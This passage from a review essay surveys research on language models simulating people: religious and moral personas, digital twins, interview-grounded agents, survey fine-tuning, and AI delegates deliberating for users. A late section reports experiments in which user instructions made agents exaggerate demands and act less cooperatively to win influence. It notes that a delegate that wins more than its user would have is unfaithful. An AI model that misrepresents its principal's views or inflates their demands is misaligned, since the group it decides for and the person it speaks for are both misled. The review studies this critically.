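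The same model could mention religion too rarely by default and too often when given a religious persona. Suppose Catholics bring their faith into 40% of the advice they give about marriage. A model might mention religion in 8% of its answers without a persona and in 95% when told to answer as a Catholic. AllFaith tests models only without a persona. Wingate and colleagues leave prompts that align a model with a faith to future work, so their results don't show whether a model given such a prompt would also leave religion out.

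### Advice about changing religion

Models also treat religions differently when they do discuss them. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) had simulated users tell 20 models that they had belonged to one religion all their lives and now felt drawn to another. They tested every pair of 14 options, including atheism and agnosticism, in both directions, which gave 182 conversions and 3,640 answers. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging the change) to 7 (strongly encouraging it). As a check, six people rated 28 of the answers, and GPT-5.4's rating was within one point of theirs 88% of the time.

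For each religion, the researchers calculated

directional preference = average rating when the user wants to join − average rating when the user wants to leave.

A positive figure means that models encourage people to join the religion more than to leave it. The average across all 20 models was highest for Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism, and lowest for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The average for Buddhism was near zero, but only because models disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it, while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two others disfavoured it.

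Israelsen and colleagues decline to say whether these asymmetries amount to religious bias. Religions differ in how open they are to converts, how much they demand of members and whether they tolerate other beliefs. Some don't accept new members, so cautioning a would-be convert to one of them may be good advice.

Such facts are a fair reason for restraint, but they can't be the whole explanation, because they are the same for every model and the models often disagreed. Differences between religions accounted for about 30% of the variance in the ratings. Another 15% came from some models being more encouraging than others, and 21% from particular models treating particular religions differently. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that training after the first stage is responsible. They also acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-5.4 described the task as detecting bias, which may have affected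 its ratings.

In this study, the models gave advice in their own voice and didn't speak for any religion. But some answers show what a model might draw on if asked to speak for one. When a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned failed prophecies and what former members say people lose by leaving. Someone considering conversion may need to know this, but these are the views of critics and former members, and a model that relied on them while answering as a Witness would misrepresent the group. Israelsen and colleagues didn't test whether models do this.

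### Whether portrayals drift towards the model's own outlook

A model asked to speak for a tradition might give answers partway between those the tradition supports and those the model gives without a persona. This would distort the portrayal only if the model's default outlook differs from that of the tradition's adherents.

For *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Compared with a national sample of Americans, the models on average judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely, with the widest gap for loyalty. For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. The newest models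 in the study date from 2025, and Kirgis calls his results preliminary because they rest on one set of questions and one human sample.

A model's default outlook can also depend on how researchers ask. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two people or groups. They sorted the models' reasons into consequentialist ones, which appeal to outcomes, and deontological ones, which appeal to duties and rights. Models gave mostly deontological reasons when they reasoned before deciding, but consequentialist reasons were more common when they decided first and explained afterwards. It is therefore unclear whether a model would depart further from its default by speaking as a utilitarian or as a Kantian. The sorting is also debatable, because Samway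 and colleagues count saving the vulnerable as a deontological reason, although a utilitarian might favour it for its effects. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related point about politics. When a model is told to answer as a voter, legislator or judge, the paper treats its positions as belonging to that role and not as general commitments.

Some of a model's beliefs may be harder to change than its moral verdicts. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models an 18-item questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, where "alive" means having intentions rather than being a mechanism indifferent to us. On average, the models scored below people on all four scales, with the largest gap on "alive". The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range on three scales and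 just below it on the fourth, while the version with further training scored lower on the first three. Many religions teach that the world has a purpose, so a delegate that kept this default would start from a premise their adherents reject.

The prompt "You are a philosopher" had no effect on any of the four scales. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care raised the scores for "safe" and "alive" by about 0.6 standard deviations. It also changed the models' answers on more than half of the 119 positions in a second survey about reality, knowledge and morality. This suggests that describing a worldview may change a model's answers more than naming a role does. But none of the roles tested was religious, and "You are a Catholic" contains much more information about someone's beliefs than "You are a philosopher" does.

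One-line religious prompts have some effect on a model's answers. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) added short statements of faith to a model's instructions, such as that it was a Christian who believed in the truth of the Bible, and compared its answers to general questions about religion with those it gave without the statement. A statistical test detected the change in 73 of 77 cases for GPT-4o and 76 of 77 for Claude Sonnet 4, with one false alarm in 23 for each. The test did not measure whether the answers moved closer to what Christians say.

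Drift towards the default would be simple to measure with the right data. For any question on a numerical scale, let

drift = (adherents' average − persona's average) ÷ (adherents' average − model's average with no persona).

Drift is 0 if the persona matches the adherents and 1 if the persona makes no difference. It is negative if the persona exaggerates the adherents' views. Suppose a tradition's adherents rate disobeying one's parents at 3.4 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4, and a model with no persona rates it at 2. A persona that answers 2.7 has a drift of 0.5, and one that answers 4 has a drift of about −0.4.

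This calculation needs answers to the same questions from a tradition's adherents, from a model without a persona, and from the model with one. Kirgis has answers from people and from models without personas, but none from models with personas. Kröger and Barkett, like Lopez-Sola and colleagues, compare models with and without a persona, but have no answers from adherents. The claim that portrayals of religious people shift towards a model's default is therefore an inference.

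Other studies give mixed evidence of drift. The models Suchecki and Florès tested made Europeans seem less religious than they were, which is consistent with drift, but most of the models Jeoung and colleagues tested exaggerated how far Republicans' moral views differ from Democrats'. Drift therefore probably varies by model and question.

### Other traditions and the missing experiment

Much of the evidence on non-Western traditions concerns stereotypes. According to Wingate and colleagues, a 2024 study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that Llama and Mistral models stereotyped Eastern religions and were especially likely to refuse requests about Judaism and Islam. Israelsen and colleagues report that a 2021 study by Abid and colleagues found violence in 66% of GPT-3's continuations of text about Muslims, compared with 5–15% for other religions. Neither result shows how well a model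 would answer as a Buddhist or a Muslim. Israelsen and colleagues' own study included Hindus, Buddhists and Sikhs but no tribal or folk religions, and it didn't test whether the prompt's language matters. For philosophical traditions, the Dennett study covers one author, and Samway and colleagues studied how models reason by default, not how well they speak for utilitarians or Kantians.

There is much less evidence for moral and religious traditions than for demographic groups. Researchers have used surveys to compare thousands of simulated Americans and Europeans with the people they were meant to match. We searched for a study in which adherents of a moral or religious tradition judged a model answering as one of them and did not find one, though one may exist.

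Such an experiment would cover several traditions, including at least one non-Western religion and one school of philosophy. Researchers would put the same practical questions to each tradition's adherents and scholars, to outsiders imitating adherents, and to models with and without a persona. Adherents and scholars would then judge the answers separately, without knowing who had written them. Their judgments would show whether a model satisfies ordinary members, experts, both or neither. Some adherents could also study the questions together for a day or two and answer again, which would give a rough idea of what they would hold on reflection.

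The judges should also see some deliberate stereotypes and some answers from real adherents with unusual views. If they accepted the stereotypes as readily as typical members' answers, or rejected the unusual adherents' answers, their acceptance of a model's answers would be weak evidence that the model had represented the tradition. To check for flattening, the researchers would need many answers from each model to the same question.

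## Whether more information about a person removes the distortion

Most of the simulated people described so far began as a label or a short profile. Replacing the label with a name, or raising the temperature, helped only a little. Optimists expect caricature to fade once a model has more information, and *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* names context-rich prompts and further training on social science data as promising directions. The idea is reasonable because a model given only the label "Republican" has little to use except what it associates with Republicans, whereas a person's own account of their job, church and family gives it other reasons for an answer. But a longer profile isn't a sure remedy, since Pew's digital twins had long profiles and still exaggerated group differences.

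### Two-hour interviews

The best evidence that more information about a person reduces the distortion comes from a study of 1,052 American adults. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built a voice program that interviewed each person for roughly two hours about their life story and views on social issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

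In a 2026 revision of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered as each participant, with different information each time. Park and colleagues kept the target questions out of the profiles and dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. The last column of the table shows each score divided by the participants' own consistency.

| Basis for the answers | Survey answers that matched exactly | Relative to people's consistency |
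|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) recounts that the first version of the study became known for a score of 85% with interviews, against about 70% with demographics. Relative figures like these sound impressive partly because a method that ignores the person entirely scores 75%. Demographic facts close about 5% of the gap between that method and people's own consistency, the interview closes half, and the interview and survey answers together close two-thirds.

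Counting exact matches rewards a model for always giving the most common answer, but Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions in the whole sample, including these five.

| | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average error in a question's mean, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
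| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The extra information closed 46–64% of the gap on seven of the eight measures, but it didn't fully close the gap on any measure. Ideology correlated with attitudes at 0.57 in the less-informed agents, 0.38 in the better-informed agents and 0.26 in people, so it accounted for 32%, 14% and 7% of the variance, respectively. Its share was therefore still about twice as large in the better-informed agents as in people. Some of that excess may be flattening rather than caricature.

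Another test compared each agent's answers with the person's own answers and with those predicted from the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Agents given only the short self-description were closer to the demographic prediction than to the person, by 15.6 percentage points. Agents given the interview and survey answers were closer to the person, by 3.6 points.

More information also made accuracy more equal between most groups. With demographics alone, the ideological groups with the highest and lowest accuracy differed by 7.9 points. With interviews and surveys, the gap was 5.2 points, the same as the gap in people's own consistency. The gap by education fell from 6.9 points to 2.7. However, the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9, and the interview alone widened the gap by race by 1.8 points. The interview alone didn't significantly reduce the ideological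 gap, so the reduction seen with both sources probably came mostly from the survey answers.

Much of what the interviews contributed was information close to the survey answers themselves. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Bullet-point summaries of the interviews gave 68.7% accuracy, almost as high as the transcripts, so what people said mattered more than how they said it. A random fifth of the transcript still gave 67.1%.

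The interviews didn't help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Whatever information they were given about a person, the agents behaved more like the self-interested players of economic theory than people did.

Three of the researchers, including Park, founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the study afterwards. The original preregistration did not include the distortion measures or the agents with survey answers.

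### Digital twins with 500 answers

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether a rich profile helps with questions nobody had answered before. Their participants had already answered more than 500 questions on demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. GPT-4.1 received all of a person's answers and played that person in 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. In all, 1,784 of these people also took part in the studies themselves.

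For each outcome, the researchers calculated

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between a person's answer and the twin's ÷ length of the scale).

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The researchers also correlated the twins' answers with the people's.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
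| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Going from 14 facts about a person to more than 500 answers raised accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically significant. It raised the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers by about 0.05, which increased their shared variance from roughly 2% to 4%.

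Correlation can improve without accuracy improving when more information helps a model rank people but not predict their actual scores. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while a model given their full profiles might answer 3 and 5. The second pair of answers ranks them correctly, but each answer is still off by one point.

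The twins' answers were also flattened and stereotyped. They varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was 25% of the scale away from the real person's answer, but only 13% away from the answer the model gave when given only the person's demographics. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. Models given a summary about a tenth as long as the full profile did about as well as those given the full profile.

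Even the averages were fairly inaccurate. They differed from the real ones by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error researchers would expect from asking eight to ten people.

Polling may show a similar pattern. Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one system of twins came within about two points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval and on voting for Congress, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Larger models and more data didn't help. The survey firm Verasight, which has a commercial interest in human respondents, published these results.

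### Detail that a model invents

Real information about people is expensive to collect. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Having a model write detailed personas is cheaper. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with about a million personas.

The simplest personas came from census data on age, sex, race and state, with no model involved. For the next kind, a model added facts such as education and occupation from fixed lists. It then added less standardised details, such as political affiliation and leisure interests. For the most detailed kind, the model wrote a free-form description of a person who fitted the census data.

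In a simulation of the 2024 presidential election, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them. The personas based on census data came closest to the real result, and the simulated electorate moved further left as the model supplied more detail. With free-form descriptions, every state voted Democratic. The drift also appeared in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, although the model's training text presumably included those results.

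One possible reason is that the model now also generates the mix of backstories, which normally comes from a real survey. Suppose a state has 45% Democrats and 55% Republicans, and everyone votes for their own party. If the model makes 60% of its invented residents Democrats, the Democrat wins 60% of the simulated vote, even though the model predicts each invented person's vote correctly.

The descriptions of the invented people also often used words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. Li, Chen and colleagues think this positive, emotional tone led to the skewed answers. They didn't test that explanation, and someone who is proud of their family and community could easily be a Republican. One model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right instead, so the direction of the error varies by model.

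DAPLab, a Columbia University research group, calls the drift a "blue-shift" and attributes it to richer descriptions. But added detail can't be the whole cause, because Park and colleagues' agents had far more of it, all from real people, and their answers leaned conservative by only 0.01 standard deviations.

### Partisans' mistakes about each other

Invented life stories can still be useful. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) used them to test whether a persona answers the way a group's members would or the way outsiders imagine they would.

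A correct answer often can't distinguish the two, because an outsider may also know what most Republicans think about gun control. Kang and colleagues therefore chose questions that partisans tend to get wrong. Democrats and Republicans overestimate how willing the other party is to subvert democracy, and they think the other party judges them more harshly than it does. A model that relied only on its information about Republicans would give the same estimate of them whether it was playing a Democrat or a Republican. To reproduce partisans' mistakes, it has to change its estimates of each party depending on which side it is playing.

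This is a better test of an insider's view than an ordinary opinion question, but passing it doesn't prove that a persona has that view, because political scientists have documented these mistakes and an informed outsider could imitate them. Kang and colleagues compared the personas with real partisans, not with outsiders pretending to be partisans.

The researchers had base models answer up to ten open-ended interview questions as an imaginary person, which produced life stories averaging about 2,100 words. A second model rejected replies that contradicted earlier ones or contained stray material such as computer code. The researchers then matched the personas to real survey respondents by demographics and party.

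In one survey, partisans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. The table shows how much more favourably a party's own members rated it than its opponents did, as a range covering both parties.

| | Gap in points | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Real partisans | 1.61–1.63 | 2.21–2.26 |
| Mistral Small, demographic facts | 0.05–0.12 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Mistral Small, short life story | 1.00–1.01 | 0.83–0.91 |
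| Mistral Small, long life story | 1.02–1.07 | 1.00–1.27 |
| GPT-4o, notes on the life story | 1.26–1.49 | 3.63–3.76 |

With only demographic facts, Mistral Small, a base model, showed almost no hostility between the parties. Life stories restored about two-thirds of it. The study is therefore evidence that more detail can restore a difference that a base model understates, but not that it reduces caricature. GPT-4o, the only instruction-tuned model in the comparison, answered from notes that other models had written in the role of experts such as psychologists. Its gap between the parties was close to the real one in points but about 65% too large in standard deviations, because its answers had only about half the real spread.

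Partisans misjudge how the other side sees them. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the direction of this error when it was given a life story, but not when it had only demographic facts. Longer stories also brought Mistral Small's answers on this survey closer to people's. Rejecting inconsistent replies reduced Mistral Small's error by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

Two differences could explain why invented detail helped here and harmed the election simulations. Kang and colleagues used base models to write the detail, whereas Li, Chen and colleagues used models with further training, which may tend to write pleasant characters. Kang and colleagues also took the mix of parties from real respondents, so the writing model couldn't fill the sample with Democrats. Neither study varied these two factors separately.

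### Training on survey answers

Researchers can also change the model instead of the prompt. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four base models on 3,229 Pew questions, with the answers of 22 American groups. For each group and question, training reduced the loss

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ), summed over the possible answers,

where pᵢ is the share of the group that gives answer i and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. The loss is 0 only when the model gives every answer its real share. Like cross-entropy, it penalises a model for dropping a minority opinion.

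Suh and colleagues measured error by Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance answers would have to move along the scale to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. They tested the models on Pew questions about other topics and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

| | New Pew topics | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
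| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of real people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training closed 40–50% of the gap between the best prompt and another sample of real people. More data would help, but slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate that a dataset 25 times larger would lower one of the smaller models' error on the Pew questions to 0.07, still more than twice the error of a real sample.

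The gains extended to groups that the researchers had left out of training. For Llama 2 7B, training closed an average of 45% of the gap to real samples for four excluded age groups, compared with 47% for the groups included in training. This is encouraging, but people over 65 are also Southerners, Republicans and graduates, so their opinions were already in the training data under other labels. The result therefore doesn't show that the method would work for a community that surveys have missed. Ziaei's trained model lost nearly all the disagreement among Nigerians, which is a reason not to assume that it would.

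Answers to new questions seem harder to predict than answers from new groups. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) trained models on survey answers from many countries and found slightly larger errors on unseen questions than on unseen countries. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a small trained model had an error of 0.045, measured by total variation distance, on held-out questions from surveys like those in its training data, compared with 0.051 for a statistical model based on demographics. On a separate set of new questions, however, the trained model's error was 0.047, while Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 0.033 with only a few examples in its prompt.

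Training also works much better when the model has a person's interviews and surveys than when it has only their demographics. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5 27B, on some participants' answers and had it predict other participants' answers to the same questions. The trained model was right 62.2% of the time with demographics alone and 75.2% with interviews and surveys, up from 69.0% before training. The version with interviews and surveys closed a median of 69% of the distortion gaps, compared with 28% for the demographic version.

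### Relevance, length and source

The topics a profile covers seem to matter more than its length. Park and colleagues' interviews covered politics, family and religion, and helped most on survey questions about such topics. They didn't help with economic games. Most of the questions in Peng and colleagues' profiles concerned personality, but most of their new studies were about other things. The full profile did raise the correlation for one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, from 0.105 to 0.555, perhaps because that feeling is close to what personality tests measure.

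This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, questions and measures of success. Within Park and colleagues' study, the short self-description, which gave no improvement over demographics, differed from the interview in length and subject. Nobody has compared invented details with real ones while keeping the model and the amount of text the same.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one model several profiles of each person. The profiles would be equally long, but some would concern the subject of the questions and others wouldn't. Some would contain the person's own words, and others would contain details that a base model or an instruction-tuned model had invented to fit the person's demographics. The researchers should report both the gaps between groups, in points, and the spread within them, to tell a reduction in caricature from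 a reduction in flattening.

If it turns out that information about a person must be relevant to the question to help, it will be least useful for new subjects, where researchers are most tempted to use simulation. They would first have to ask the group's members about something closely related.

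## What happens when AI agents deliberate on people's behalf

When an AI delegate speaks or votes for someone, a wrong answer can change what a group decides, and the person may never find out. In a simulated survey, a wrong answer misleads whoever reads the survey. Researchers have studied AI delegates less than simulated surveys. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites a review of over 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a few of which involved a structured handover of decisions.

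### Judging a delegate by the outcome

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a representative as faithful if the group reaches an outcome equivalent to the one it would have reached with the person taking part. Two outcomes are equivalent if they are equally good, on average, for the people concerned. By this standard, a representative doesn't have to say exactly what the person would have said.

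They argue that imitation is "too strong" a standard because it penalises differences in style that don't affect the decision. They also call it "too weak" because a delegate that imitates someone almost perfectly can still make small errors that add up over several rounds as the process responds to them.

Whether an error matters depends on how the group decides. Suppose five people are deciding how much to spend on a park, and they want to spend $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $50 million. The group could adopt the median (the middle figure) or the average.

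| What the delegate gets wrong | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 30 |
| Asks for 90 on behalf of the person who wants 50 | 30 | 38 |
| Asks for 38 on behalf of the person who wants 30 | 38 | 31.6 |

If the group adopts the median, a delegate can caricature the person who wants to spend the most without changing the decision, while a much smaller error about the person in the middle changes it by 8 million. If the group adopts the average, the caricature changes the decision more than the smaller error does.

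Flattening can change the result of a vote or leave it the same. Suppose 60 of the 100 members of one group support a proposal, as do 20 of the 80 members of another. If each member's AI delegate votes as that member would, the proposal loses by 100 votes to 80. If every delegate votes with its group's majority instead, the proposal wins by 100 to 80. If only the first group were voting, the proposal would pass either way.

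A delegate could therefore pass the test simply because its vote never made a difference. Jarrett and colleagues' formal measure guards against this by considering a whole set of decision procedures and taking the worst case:

error = the largest gap, over all the procedures considered, between the expected payoff with the real people and the expected payoff with their representatives.

The delegate that asks for 90 has no error if the set contains only the median rule, but a large error if the set also contains the average.

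Under this standard, a delegate also does nothing wrong by leaving out a person's objection if the group would have ignored it anyway. The person might still want others to hear it, and Wang and colleagues' complaint about models speaking for marginalised groups is partly that people lose the chance to be heard.

### Replacing people's critiques

Jarrett and colleagues tested their standard on data from British groups that tried to agree on a written statement about a political question, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. Each group had three to five members, who wrote their opinions separately. A language model acting as mediator drafted a statement, the members criticised it, and the mediator revised it. The data covered 1,662 of these discussions and 2,290 people.

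The researchers trained two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write the critiques. Each model's input was the person's opinion on the question, the draft statement, and what that person had written about other questions. In discussions held out from training, the researchers then replaced either one member's critique or everyone's with model-written ones and had the mediator revise the draft again.

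One participant had supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model wrote a critique that agreed with the draft and raised the same worry. The smaller one wrote only that the draft captured the nuances well.

The researchers scored the final statements with a model that predicts how strongly each participant would agree with a statement. Predicted agreement fell little or not at all when the critiques came from the trained models, but fell significantly when they came from untrained versions of the same models.

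A second model compared the new statements with those produced from the real critiques. When the researchers replaced one critique, even the small untrained model came within about 13 percentage points of the best possible score. When they replaced all the critiques, the shortfall grew to about 30 points. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to disregard critiques that differ from the rest. One bad delegate may therefore do little harm among real people, because their critiques outweigh its own, but a group of only bad delegates has no real critiques to correct for theirs.

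Models trained with only demographic facts about a person, besides the person's opinion and the draft, were much worse at predicting the real critiques than models that had seen the person's writing on other questions. Adding demographic facts to that writing made almost no difference.

This evidence is encouraging, but the task was fairly easy. The person had already written an opinion on the question, so the model only had to work out how someone with that opinion would react to a draft. The researchers didn't ask the participants whether they accepted the new statements. They also say that people should use such representatives to simulate decisions, not to replace human accountability for them.

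*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a theoretical study of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Artificial delegates learned how participants vote and stood in for those who were absent. The results were similar to those under full turnout.

### Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate for real users who are mostly absent. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe the platform, which they built, and analyse its first 140 deliberations.

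An agent interviews its user and keeps notes in a free-text memory, which it uses in every deliberation. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the user's views, and writes a short opinion on the user's behalf. Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, and it first interviews them about the topic.

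The agents then choose a statement for the whole group. Any agent can propose one, and every agent ranks all the proposals. The platform picks a winner by the Schulze method, which counts how many agents prefer each statement to each of the others. A statement that beats every other one head to head wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of victories, judging each chain by its narrowest victory. The platform places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents return to move it.

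Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions within each deliberation were by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| From memory, by an agent running outside the platform | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without the user began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Almost all of those agents had what Low and colleagues call a substantial memory, a threshold of only 200 characters, or about two sentences.

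Agents with longer profiles tended to write opinions slightly more similar to those of other agents (correlation +0.15). This matches the finding that a profile's relevance matters more than its length. An agent whose memory doesn't cover the topic may give the answer the model would give for anyone, which fits the view that models answer as a group's typical member.

Similarity is only a proxy for fidelity, though. If users agree, faithful opinions should be alike, and an agent that invented views at random would score well on diversity. Low and colleagues argue that the mix of users can't fully explain the difference between the two kinds of opinion. But users who chose to be interviewed may have held stronger or more unusual views, and with only 33 opinions from interviews, a few such people could greatly affect the result. A better test would have users write their own opinions before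 seeing their agent's, then compare the two.

Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform had ever revised an opinion. Many of the other 83 probably never looked, though they may have been content with what their agents wrote. When a user corrects their agent's memory, the correction affects later deliberations but not earlier opinions on similar subjects.

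Low and colleagues also compared the platform's winning statements with those from nine other methods, across ten deliberations. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents and how easily a policymaker could act on it. Both judges rated the platform's statements the most representative, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being actionable. Statements from a single prompt that asked a model to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

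The researchers conclude that specific statements are less representative, but their two judges disagreed. Among the agents for which each judge gave a consistent verdict, one judge preferred the specific statement to a baseline for only 26%, and the other for 87%. Both judges also relied on the agents' profiles and opinions, so if an agent had misrepresented its user, a statement could suit the agent but not the user.

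### Why the agents agreed at once

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago ran a much larger set of deliberations. They first had groups of agents write rules for swarms of AI agents that work together with little human supervision. Each deliberating agent interviewed a simulated person, whose life story a language model had written, and then spoke for that person in the group. A separate agent, the Policy Writer, drafted and revised the rules.

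All 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The simulated people rated how well policies represented their perspective. On average, they gave their own group's policy 4.65 out of 5 and a policy from a group they had no part in 3.97. Who took part therefore affected the policies, but the simulated people were satisfied with nearly any policy.

The task made agreement easy. Each policy could contain up to ten rules, so the Policy Writer could often add what one person wanted without removing what another wanted. In 90% of cases, people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy. Most policies also had a lot in common, and 916 of the 1,000 required human approval for some kinds of action. Real people might have objected to the cost or vagueness of all these rules.

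Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to a task where agents couldn't satisfy everyone. A group had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were requiring consent, limiting government surveillance, minimising the data that companies use, and paying people for their data.

### Which agents get their way

The main experiment covered 5,947 of these budget deliberations, again with simulated people. Anthis and colleagues randomly varied the instructions each person gave their agent, the order in which the agents spoke, and the model behind each agent. They measured a person's influence by how similar the group's budget was to the person's, scored as 100 minus the total variation distance in percentage points. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group decides on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the similarity is 90.

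People had more influence when they told their agent to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to ask for specific percentages. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than each of the other four models, and Mistral Large had less. Telling an agent to argue more analytically, with evidence and logic instead of personal appeals, made no significant difference.

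Some people told their agent to exaggerate. If they wanted 60% for a priority and the draft gave it 40%, the agent was to demand 100%. Exaggerating worked better than giving no figures but less well than asking for what the person wanted.

A second experiment with 6,000 deliberations used only Google's Gemini models. The pattern was the same, except that honest and exaggerated figures no longer differed significantly. The table shows the sizes of the effects.

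| Change | Gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| 10 more words per message | 0.36 |
| One point less cooperative, on a scale from 1 to 10 | 0.34 |
| Asking for specific percentages | 2.45 |
| Asking for exaggerated percentages | 2.12 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.75 |
| Using Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.28 |

These effects look small, but so is the effect of having an agent at all. A group's budget was 75.0% similar to the budget of a person it included and 68.8% similar to that of a person it didn't, a difference of 6.2 points. If the effect of cooperativeness is constant along the scale, going from the most to the least cooperative setting makes a difference of about 3 points, half as much as having an agent.

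This is a problem for equal representation. Two people with equally accurate agents could have unequal influence because one agent wrote more, or because one person could afford a better model. People who learn this can also exploit it by telling their agents to be long-winded and stubborn. If everyone does this, nobody gains an advantage and the discussion gets worse. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) uses game theory to study the strategic choices of people whom AI represents.

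By Jarrett and colleagues' standard, an agent should give way in a discussion when its user would have. An agent that wins more than its user would have won has changed the outcome, so its greater influence doesn't make it more faithful, even if the user is delighted.

### How people felt about being represented

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans, who each tried three ways of setting a budget. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

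On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated the direct discussion 7.6 on average, the agents 6.9 and the single model 6.1. According to the study's summary, the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct discussion. That figure appears to come from a separate questionnaire, since the agents closed only a little over half the gap on the 10-point scale. Participants rated the agents about as fair as the direct discussion.

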